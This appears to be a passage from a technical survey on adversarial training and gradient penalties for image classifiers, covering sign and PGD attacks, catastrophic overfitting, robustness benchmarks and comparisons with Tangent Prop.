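With limited data, the effect on standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary test images, depends on whether the changes occur naturally. Photographed house numbers already vary in orientation, so learning to ignore small rotations helps. Compared with standard training, worst-of-ten training with output matching raised standard accuracy by 0.6 points on house numbers but lowered it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.

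The model also needs to be flexible, as Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) show in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. If the family contains a classifier that is right on every copy, adding copies reduces the number of labelled examples that training needs. Otherwise, copies can do harm even though all their labels are correct. In one of their examples, every photograph of a land bird has land in the background and every photograph of a water bird has water. Swapping the background leaves the bird, and so the label, unchanged. Suppose the available classifiers can use only the background. The rule "water means water bird" is right on every real photograph, and the opposite rule is wrong on every one. Over both backgrounds, however, each rule has an average error of 50% and a worst-case error of 100%, so neither kind of training favours the correct rule. Training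 on the original photographs alone would find it. Shao and colleagues prove that in such cases an optimal algorithm has to know which examples are originals and which are copies. A model that can recognize the bird itself avoids this problem because it can be right on both backgrounds.

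## Adversarial training: the worst change within a norm ball

With a norm ball, training still lowers the highest loss over the allowed set S(x), but S(x) now contains every image within ε of x, whether or not a familiar change such as a shift or rotation could produce it. Engstrom and colleagues could try 775 rotations and shifts of each image, but an ℓ∞ ball around an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, one for each way of raising or lowering every pixel by ε. That is too many to try, so a program has to follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful corner.

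### The sign attack

The quickest search takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as linear near x, so that its gradient at x predicts its value throughout the ball. If darkening a pixel raises the loss, the worst change darkens that pixel by the full ε, and if lightening it raises the loss, the worst change lightens it by ε. The altered image is

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" turns each of its entries into +1 or −1. This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

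The step is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model with one weight per pixel. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin be m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). A change η adds the sum of y·wᵢ·ηᵢ over all pixels to the margin. No ηᵢ can exceed ε in size, so each term can fall to −ε|wᵢ| and no lower. The pixels can all reach their lowest terms at once, so the worst change lowers the margin by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, ‖w‖₁, and the worst-case loss is

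log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

Here is an invented example with four pixels, y = +1, b = 0.9 and ε = 0.25.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Worst change | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Altered value | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The original margin is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.25 − 1.05 + 0.9 = 1.0. The weights have an ℓ1 norm of 5, so the attack lowers the margin by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, to −0.25. The answer is now wrong, and the loss has risen from 0.31 to 0.83.

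The effect grows with the number of pixels. If all 784 weights of an MNIST classifier have magnitude 0.05, the worst change lowers the margin by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. Random noise from the same range typically changes it by about 0.2, because most contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic model to tell 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and the attack raised the error to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since these networks also behave almost linearly over short distances.

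The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the same norm to the loss no matter how well the model does. In the worst-case loss, however, the term is inside the exponential, so its effect shrinks as the margin grows. If the margin in the example were 10, the attack would raise the loss only from 0.00005 to 0.00016. For deep networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, whereas first-layer weight decay with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

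### Better accuracy on ordinary digits

For a deep network the sign step is only an approximation to the worst change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered image:

α L(f(x), y) + (1 − α) L(f(x + ε sign(∇ₓL)), y)

They set α to 0.5, which worked well enough that they tried no other value. The program recomputes the altered images throughout training, so they always target the current version of the network.

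Much of the early interest was in accuracy on unaltered inputs, as it had been with virtual examples. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.78% over five runs, and it resisted the sign attack better. When the attack did succeed, the network assigned its wrong answer an average probability of 81%.

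Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained on the altered images alone, with ε = 0.08. A network with two hidden layers of 800 units reached an error of 0.78%, compared with a published 1.40% for ordinary training of the same architecture. The extra passes made each epoch (one run through the training data) take about 70% longer. On CIFAR-10 the benefit depended on how the images were prepared. A convolutional network's error fell from 14.50% to 13.62% with one method and rose from 15.65% to 17.09% with another, even though ε was only 0.01.

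Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished their method from ordinary augmentation because adversarial examples, unlike shifted digits, are unlikely to occur naturally. They compared it to active learning, in which a person labels new points that the model selects. Adversarial training replaces the person with a rule that copies the label from the nearby real example. Virtual examples also take their labels from real ones, but their designer knows that the transformation preserves the label. In adversarial training, the only evidence for this is that the change is small.

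The difference also matters for accuracy. Chen and colleagues' explanation of why copies reduce variance assumes that a transformed example is about as likely to occur in the data as the original. Adversarial examples don't meet that assumption, so the explanation gives no reason to expect them to improve accuracy.

### Searching in several steps

A network that resists a one-step attack may still fail against a more thorough search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began with the objective itself:

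minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the change to the input. The inner maximization finds an attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. Madry and colleagues trace objectives of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Teo and colleagues' worst-case loss from 2007 has the same structure, but their problem was manageable because it was convex, and the problem for a deep network is not.

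To approximate the inner maximum, the algorithm uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
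5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image, keeping the original label.

On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and seven steps of 2. A pixel with the value 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

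The radius determines which invariance the network should learn, while the step size and number of steps determine how well the search covers the ball. On MNIST they used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius (14 versus 8, and 0.4 versus 0.3), so a search from the centre can reach the edge and still change direction. One random start per image is enough during training, because the image gets a new start in the next epoch.

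Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a radius at which an attack can turn every digit into the same grey image. The paper had tested its network only with the one-step attack.

Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search over rotations and shifts often stopped at a low peak of the loss. Gradient search seems to do much better in norm balls. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different peaks, often far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient search rarely reaches.

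These were their CIFAR-10 results for a wide network with a radius of 8/255, from a paper that appeared at a conference in 2018:

| Training | Unaltered | One-step attack | 7-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Seven-step training lowered this network's standard accuracy by 7.9 points. A network one-tenth as wide lost 13.3 points, from 92.7% to 79.4%. Very small MNIST networks predicted the same digit for every image, which made them perfectly invariant but useless as classifiers. A larger MNIST network classified 98.8% of the unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

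### Why the gradient at the worst point works

The parameter update in step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, explains why this dependence can be ignored during training.

Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball, and let δ* be the change that produces it at the current parameters. For any other parameters θ′, φ(θ′) is at least as large as the loss on x + δ*, because δ* is still in the ball. The two are equal at the current parameters, so the gap between them has a minimum there. If both functions are differentiable at that point, the gradient of the gap is zero, so φ and the loss on x + δ* have the same gradient. Danskin's theorem guarantees that φ is differentiable if the loss has a continuous gradient and δ* is the only maximizer.

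The argument can fail when two allowed changes tie for the highest loss. Suppose the loss is 1 + θ for one change and 1 − θ for the other. At θ = 0 both losses are 1, and any step that lowers one raises the other, so the maximum increases either way. Mądry and colleagues state their result for any maximizer, but it requires the maximizer to be unique.

Real networks also don't meet the theorem's other assumptions. Common types of unit have corners where the gradient jumps, and the search may stop at a local peak. The update then lowers the loss at that peak but may not lower the true maximum. Still, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their experiments.

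### Catastrophic overfitting

The middle row of the table shows the effect of too weak a search. The network trained with the one-step attack got 95.1% of the images right under that attack, more than the 90.3% it got right without any attack, but none under the seven-step attack. This kind of collapse, now known as catastrophic overfitting, often happens suddenly, partway through training. It is a serious practical problem because one-step training takes much less computation than multi-step training, which takes roughly ten times as much as ordinary training.

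In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with the sign attack. The network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, though it still resisted the one-step attack. In a run with more frequent measurements, the collapse took only 75 batches.

Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Meanwhile, the cosine between the directions of the one-step training attack and a multi-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, leaving them at right angles. The one-step attack no longer produced harmful images, so the network was in effect training on ordinary ones. A test with three small steps also failed to reveal the problem, giving a robust accuracy of 86%.

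Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does almost nothing to pull them back. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation: the network overfits to the attack pattern as it would to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that it has learned to associate with an answer. The accuracy of 95.1% on attacked images fits this account. Both explanations could be right, since one describes the weights and the other the inputs.

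The simplest remedy is to start the single step from a random point in the ball. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can prevent the collapse, according to *SORA* (2026), which also describes later methods that adapt the step size or reuse earlier perturbations. Pan's method trains with one step, matches the model's outputs on the original and altered images, and resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack drops too far. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it. Robust accuracy with the reset averaged 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the method slightly outperformed a multi-step reference with about half the computation. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain sign-attack training, because the running average eventually drifts as well.

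### Accuracy and computing cost in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These are CIFAR-10 entries from April 2026:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
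| One-step training with random starts (2020) | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| Highest standard accuracy | 95.2% | 68.1% |
| Highest robust accuracy | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The entry with the highest standard accuracy combines several networks. The one with the highest robust accuracy comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. This network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Like Baird's 1990 page reader, it depends on generated examples, but they come from a generative model instead of a list of distortions.

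Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps of 2/255, which they estimated makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They fitted formulas to the results of many smaller runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. People also misread some of the attacked images, and even matching their accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as this training run.

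Reaching about the robustness of 2018 models now takes much less computation. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, using a single consumer graphics card. The resulting model had a standard accuracy of 85.0% and an accuracy of 43.6% under a 20-step attack, close to the 87.3% and 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the progress beyond that level has required larger networks, more data and more computation.

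*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 30 robust ImageNet networks from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. On average they classified 73.1% of images correctly when the images were unaltered and 46.7% under attack. On unaltered images, the ten most robust networks averaged 77.9%, and the most accurate of the 30 reached 81.5%. The robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 7.6 points, though Bunzel often had to use a related architecture for that comparison.

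Adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses fewer attack steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained three large networks for 300 epochs with a three-step attack. Each image then needs four forward and backward passes per epoch instead of one, so the training takes about as much compute as 1,200 ordinary epochs.

### What stays constant, and how far

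Adversarial training keeps the decision constant, a weaker requirement than keeping the output constant. If the highest loss in the ball is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so the classifier is always right there. That probability may still vary between, say, 0.55 and 0.99. Tangent Prop and output matching penalize such variation directly, whatever the label.

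Adversarial training requires the decision to stay constant in every direction, including those that no natural transformation produces, but only up to a distance ε from the training example. At a sharp edge between black and white, the usual CIFAR-10 ball contains shifts of at most 8/255 of a pixel, or about 0.03 pixels. Within the ball, adversarial training covers far more directions than Tangent Prop, but it covers only a small initial part of the changes that virtual examples were meant to handle.

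The requirement also applies only around training examples, so robustness around new images depends on generalization. The decision has to change somewhere between the balls around two examples of different classes, and the examples must be more than 2ε apart for both requirements to hold. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a shallow linear model cannot be constant near its training points while giving different points different outputs, but a deep network with enough units can.

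Mądry and colleagues examined their robust MNIST network to see how it did this. The first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters had become thresholds that output zero for any pixel below a certain level of ink. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a blank pixel that an attack darkens by 0.3 still produces zero. This removes faint speckle anywhere in the image, which a tangent penalty for shifts does not address. It does not help with shifts, because the thresholded strokes move with the digit. Thresholds were also not the whole mechanism. When the team built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

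## Replacing the search with a penalty on the gradient

If the loss is nearly linear throughout the norm ball, a formula gives the amount by which the worst change to an image would raise the loss, so a program doesn't have to search for that change. Training can add this amount to the loss as a gradient penalty and use only unaltered images. The formula also makes adversarial training directly comparable to Tangent Prop and training with random noise, since all three become penalties on the network's derivatives.

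### The worst change to first order

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In an ℓ∞ ball, the worst change is the step that the sign attack takes, which adds ε|gᵢ| at pixel i and ε‖g‖₁ in total. In an ℓ2 ball, the worst change points along g and adds ε‖g‖₂. For any norm,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖*

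where ‖g‖* is the dual norm, meaning the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has size 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015) derived the ℓ∞ case in *Invariant Backpropagation*, and Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived the general case in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Goodfellow and colleagues give the loss on the altered image a weight of one half, so to first order their mixture adds a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

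Tangent Prop adds the penalty μ‖J(x)t‖² to the training objective for each tangent vector t. This penalty is squared, measures change in the network's outputs instead of its loss, and covers only the directions that the designer chose.

### A model with two pixels

Suppose a model computes the score f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, and a harmless shift has the tangent vector (0, 1), so to first order the shift changes only the second pixel.

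| Method | Changes considered | Effect for weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent Prop | Along (0, 1) only | Squared response of 1² = 1 |
| Random noise with variance η² per pixel | All directions, on average | Adds (2² + 1²)η² = 5η² to the squared loss |
| Worst ℓ∞ change of size ε | All directions, at the maximum | Lowers the margin by (2 + 1)ε = 3ε |

The 1 and the 5 are comparable because both are sums of squared slopes. Copies shifted along the tangent by a random amount with variance η² would add 1 × η² to the squared loss. The 3 is on a different scale because it multiplies ε instead of a variance and measures a change in the margin. The effect of that change on the loss depends on the initial margin.

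To compare all three, one can express the worst case in squared loss too. If each pixel moves up or down by exactly ε, the score changes by 3ε, ε, −ε or −3ε. The squares of these changes average 5ε², as the noise formula predicts for a variance of ε², and the largest is 9ε². Let e be the model's error on the original input. The average loss over the four changes is e² + 5ε², while the worst is

(|e| + 3ε)² = e² + 6|e|ε + 9ε²

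With e = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the original loss is 0.04, the average loss under random noise is 0.09 and the worst-case loss is 0.25. The middle term of the worst-case loss, 6|e|ε, is the first-order penalty ε‖g‖₁, which grows in proportion to ε. Under random noise this term averages to zero because upward and downward changes cancel, so noise raises the average loss only through its variance.

As with the sign attack on logistic regression, the gap widens with the number of pixels d. With d equal weights, the worst squared change is d times the average one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for many common networks with random initial weights, the Euclidean length of an output's gradient stays the same as d grows, but its ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to √d. A larger image therefore leaves the noise penalty unchanged but makes the worst ℓ∞ change more harmful. When they enlarged CIFAR-10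 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, the loss gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to √d after training. Strong enough regularization removed the effect but lowered accuracy somewhat.

### From double backpropagation to the spectral norm

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991 and described it at length in 1992. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) calls it the earliest known attempt to penalize large derivatives with respect to the input. The method adds the squared length of the loss gradient, ‖g‖₂², to the loss. One round of backpropagation computes g, and a second computes how each weight affects its length. Drucker and LeCun wanted to improve accuracy on new data, which was also the purpose of Tangent Prop, another method LeCun co-developed.

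Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, showed that one algorithm can train both penalties. It handles terms of the form ‖Jv − b‖² and ‖Jᵀu − a‖², where J is the Jacobian, the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the user supplies the other quantities. Setting v to a tangent vector and b to zero gives Tangent Prop. Setting u to the slope of the loss with respect to each output and a to zero gives double backpropagation, because Jᵀu is then the loss gradient g. Both methods therefore limit the Jacobian, Tangent Prop along a direction among the inputs and double backpropagation along one among the outputs.

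Alexander Ororbia and colleagues proposed a gradient penalty called DataGrad in 2016 to defend against adversarial examples. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) describes it as a rediscovery of double backpropagation. DataGrad's implementation avoids the second round of backpropagation by finding an adversarial example x* and penalizing the change in loss between x and x*. If the penalty is the plain difference with weight λ, the total is

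L(x) + λ[L(x*) − L(x)] = (1 − λ)L(x) + λL(x*)

which is Goodfellow and colleagues' mixture again. At this point the penalty and adversarial training are the same procedure.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equated training on ℓ2 attacks with double backpropagation, and training on the one-step sign attack with an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient. The first equivalence is only approximate, because training on ℓ2 attacks penalises the length of the gradient, while double backpropagation, the 1992 method, penalises its square. The squared penalty pushes the gradient toward zero less strongly as the gradient shrinks, so the two penalties favour different solutions.

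They also tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 by training small convolutional networks with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or seven-step attacks, each at many strengths. All three methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The test attacks had a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), roughly a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, so the experiment supports the equivalence only for small perturbations, where a linear approximation is most likely to be accurate.

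Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a different equivalence, for multi-step attacks. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The ball is small enough that the network is exactly linear inside it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, consist of many such linear regions.
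- The attack takes very large steps before each projection back to the ball.
- The attack maximizes the distance between the outputs on the original and altered images, instead of the classification loss.

Adversarial training then amounts to penalizing the largest value of ‖Jv‖ over all input directions v of size 1. If we measure both inputs and outputs by Euclidean length, this value is the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which the network can scale a small change in the input. Tangent Prop penalizes ‖Jt‖² for a direction t that the designer supplies, whereas this penalty uses whichever direction the network currently responds to most.

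Finding the most sensitive direction takes repeated forward and backward passes through the network, much like the steps of PGD, so the spectral penalty needs as much computation as multi-step adversarial training. The loss gradient needs only one backward pass, but it is often a poor estimate of that direction. According to the 2019 paper, this is why simple gradient penalties and one-step training protect poorly against multi-step attacks.

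In its CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with the spectral penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones when tuned to the same standard accuracy. Limiting the spectral norm of each layer's weights hardly improved robustness, because that constrains the network everywhere, including regions far from any real image.

### Tangent Prop and adversarial training side by side

Demyanov and colleagues compared the methods by training convolutional networks on ten subsets of 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the strength that gave each method its lowest error. Tangent Prop used five tangent vectors, for two shifts, two scalings and rotation.

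| Training | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error | Seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21% | 34.7% | 2.8 |
| One-step adversarial | 0.89% | 34.7% | 5.4 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 1.09% | 33.1% | 4.2 |
| Tangent Prop | 1.07% | 27.2% | 15.6 |
| Tangent Prop along the loss gradient | 0.90% | 32.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty on the loss along the five tangents | 1.21% | 34.7% | 10.3 |

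Tangent Prop was by far the best method on CIFAR-10 but also the slowest. Adversarial training helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the best ε was 0.0003, the smallest value tried. Demyanov and colleagues suggest that Tangent Prop did well on CIFAR-10's photographs because its directions encode real knowledge, whereas adversarial training can suppress responses that the classifier needs.

The last two rows show separately the effects of changing the direction and changing what is penalized. Using the loss gradient as the tangent vector produced a hybrid that nearly matched adversarial training on MNIST and slightly improved results on CIFAR-10. Penalizing changes in the loss, rather than the outputs, along the five known tangents gave no benefit. The loss can stay nearly flat while the outputs vary, so limiting changes in the loss only weakly limits changes in the outputs.

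Under the sign attack, only the adversarially trained networks stayed more accurate than ordinary ones at every strength, and Tangent Prop's accuracy fell fastest. Tangent Prop was also the most sensitive to Gaussian noise. A penalty along (0, 1) similarly leaves the two-pixel model vulnerable to noise and attack, because it doesn't limit the weight of 2, which causes most of the damage. However, the CIFAR-10 robustness comparison has limited value because an ε of 0.0003 is far too small to train networks to resist the usual attacks.

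### Learning which directions to penalize

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth et al., 2018) uses attacks to choose the directions in which to penalize the gradient. During training, the method computes adversarial changes for each batch and keeps a running average of their second moments in a matrix Σ, which records how strongly the changes at each pair of pixels vary together. The penalty is proportional to gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient.

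This formula covers several earlier penalties, as the two-pixel model shows with g = (2, 1), here the gradient of the score:

- If Σ is the identity matrix, the penalty is 2² + 1² = 5, as for random noise.
- If Σ comes from the tangent vector (0, 1), the penalty is 1.
- If Σ comes from the worst change (1, 1) and its reverse, the penalty is (2 + 1)² = 9.

In a linear model, the worst direction is the same for every input, so Σ can store it. In a deep network it differs between images, and averaging over them loses most of that detail. Roth and colleagues found that mainly short-range structure remained, with changes at neighbouring pixels correlated and changes at distant pixels nearly independent. They compared the penalties with PGD training by accuracy under attack, using ten-step attacks on networks with nine hidden layers.

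| Training | MNIST, radius 32/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 4/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.8% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Plain gradient penalty | 90.0% | 46.7% | 11.2% |
| Penalty with learned Σ | 89.5% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| PGD training | 98.3% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

The learned matrix made almost no difference against these attacks. It helped against artificial noise with long-range correlations, where it beat the plain penalty by more than 25 points at the longest range tested. The failure at radius 8/255 is partly because the team chose penalty strengths to preserve standard accuracy. The penalized networks kept 83% to 84% standard accuracy at that setting, while PGD training fell to 77.7%. But at radius 4/255, PGD training had higher standard and robust accuracy.

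### Where the linear approximation fails

The two-pixel model shows the effect of a larger ε. Suppose it is a logistic classifier with a margin of 1, so its loss on the original input is 0.31 and its loss gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 0.81.

| ε | Margin after the worst change | Rise in loss, first-order formula | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
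| 1 | −2 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

The score is exactly linear here. The whole discrepancy comes from the curve of the logistic loss, which steepens as the margin falls.

A deep network adds curvature of its own, so its gradient can be small at the training image but large nearby. Suppose the loss along some direction is 1 − cos(100δ). At δ = 0 both the loss and its slope are zero, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce. At δ = 0.031, roughly the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the loss is about 2. Multi-step adversarial training can find that peak from a random start and lower it. Demyanov and colleagues similarly observed that a gradient penalty reduces only the first derivative, while training on a finite change also acts on higher derivatives.

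Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann measured how far real networks depart from linearity. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear out to the radius used in training, but ordinary networks did not. The linear approximation is therefore most accurate for networks that are already robust and least accurate at the start of training, when the network needs to change most.

A small gradient at the training images also doesn't guarantee a small gradient at new images. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average gradient norm fell on the training data but rose on the test data as training continued.

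### How close a penalty comes to adversarial training

Early results disagreed on whether a gradient penalty was enough by itself. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) concluded that the penalty alone gave some protection but not enough, and combined it with adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) reported results competitive with adversarial training. Finlay estimated the penalty from the difference between two nearby points, which allowed a robust ImageNet network to be trained in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

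*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports a closer comparison on ImageNet. Every run started from an ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. The penalty was the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, and its weight relative to the ordinary loss was 1.5 times the ε in the first-order formula. The robust accuracies were measured against AutoAttack.

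| Training | Unaltered | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time. The gap between the two methods widens with the radius, as expected from the first-order argument, but in a separate test with 100-step attacks it stayed below ten points up to a radius of 32/255. The close match at the smaller radii may make the penalty look better than it is, since the adversarial network was trained for a radius of 4/255. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered standard accuracy by about 1.5 points.

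Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over earlier work to smooth units. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so the network's gradient jumps as an input crosses from one linear region to the next. Gradient descent cannot account for those jumps when minimizing the penalty. To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no corner. Under the penalty, robust accuracy was 6.8% with ReLUs and 30.0% with GELUs. Under adversarial training, it rose only from 31.6% to 32.6%. Training with the penalty also required an optimizer that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate. Without these, even smooth networks collapsed.

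Properties of the gradient other than its size also matter. In another experiment, the team trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges in each image, without penalizing the size of the gradients. The network reached a robust accuracy of 35.0%, about 60% of that reached by adversarial training.

### What the shared mathematics says about descent

For small ε, adversarial training is a gradient penalty, and one of the earliest gradient penalties came from someone who also worked on Tangent Prop. Simon-Gabriel's co-authors included Bernhard Schölkopf, who had helped invent virtual support vectors, and Léon Bottou, who had trained on millions of deformed digits. Their paper cites double backpropagation and Bishop's work on noise. So people who knew the older methods well worked out the connection, but four years after Goodfellow and colleagues introduced one-step adversarial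 training. If DataGrad was indeed a rediscovery, it suggests that work on adversarial training reached the gradient penalty independently, more than that it took the idea from the older methods.

The equivalence is also weaker evidence than it may appear that adversarial training is closely related to Tangent Prop. Almost any method that trains on slightly altered inputs becomes a penalty on derivatives when one expands the loss in powers of the change. Leen showed this for transformed copies, and Bishop showed it for noise. The shared form therefore does not show that adversarial training is closer to Tangent Prop than to training with random noise. The spectral-norm theorem gives a more specific link, because it replaces the tangent vector chosen by the designer with the direction to which the network is most sensitive and leaves the rest of the penalty nearly unchanged.

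Replacing known directions with the loss gradient also removes the designer's knowledge of the task. In Demyanov and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, Tangent Prop along five known directions cut the error by 7.5 points, while the same penalty along the loss gradient cut it by 2.1.

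## Testing for too little and too much invariance

All of these training methods encourage an invariance without guaranteeing it, so someone has to test the finished classifier for both too little and too much invariance. Standard accuracy reveals neither fault. Robust accuracy reveals too little invariance, but it can be higher for a classifier with too much, because it counts the original label as correct for every image in the allowed set.

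### Trying every shift and rotation

If S(x) is small, a program can test every member of it, as Engstrom and colleagues did with their grid of 775 rotations and shifts. Weaker tests missed even more errors on one of their ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks than on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST network classified 81.2% of the digits correctly when a gradient search chose the rotation and shift, 51.2% under the worst of ten random choices, and only 1.2% under the worst in the full grid.

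A tester also has to combine changes. An ordinary ImageNet network got 60.4% of images right under the worst shift and 45.0% under the worst rotation, but only 31.4% under the worst combination. Checking only the largest rotations can miss failures, since the angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges. A network may also fail at an angle between two grid points, so even a grid search can overstate accuracy.

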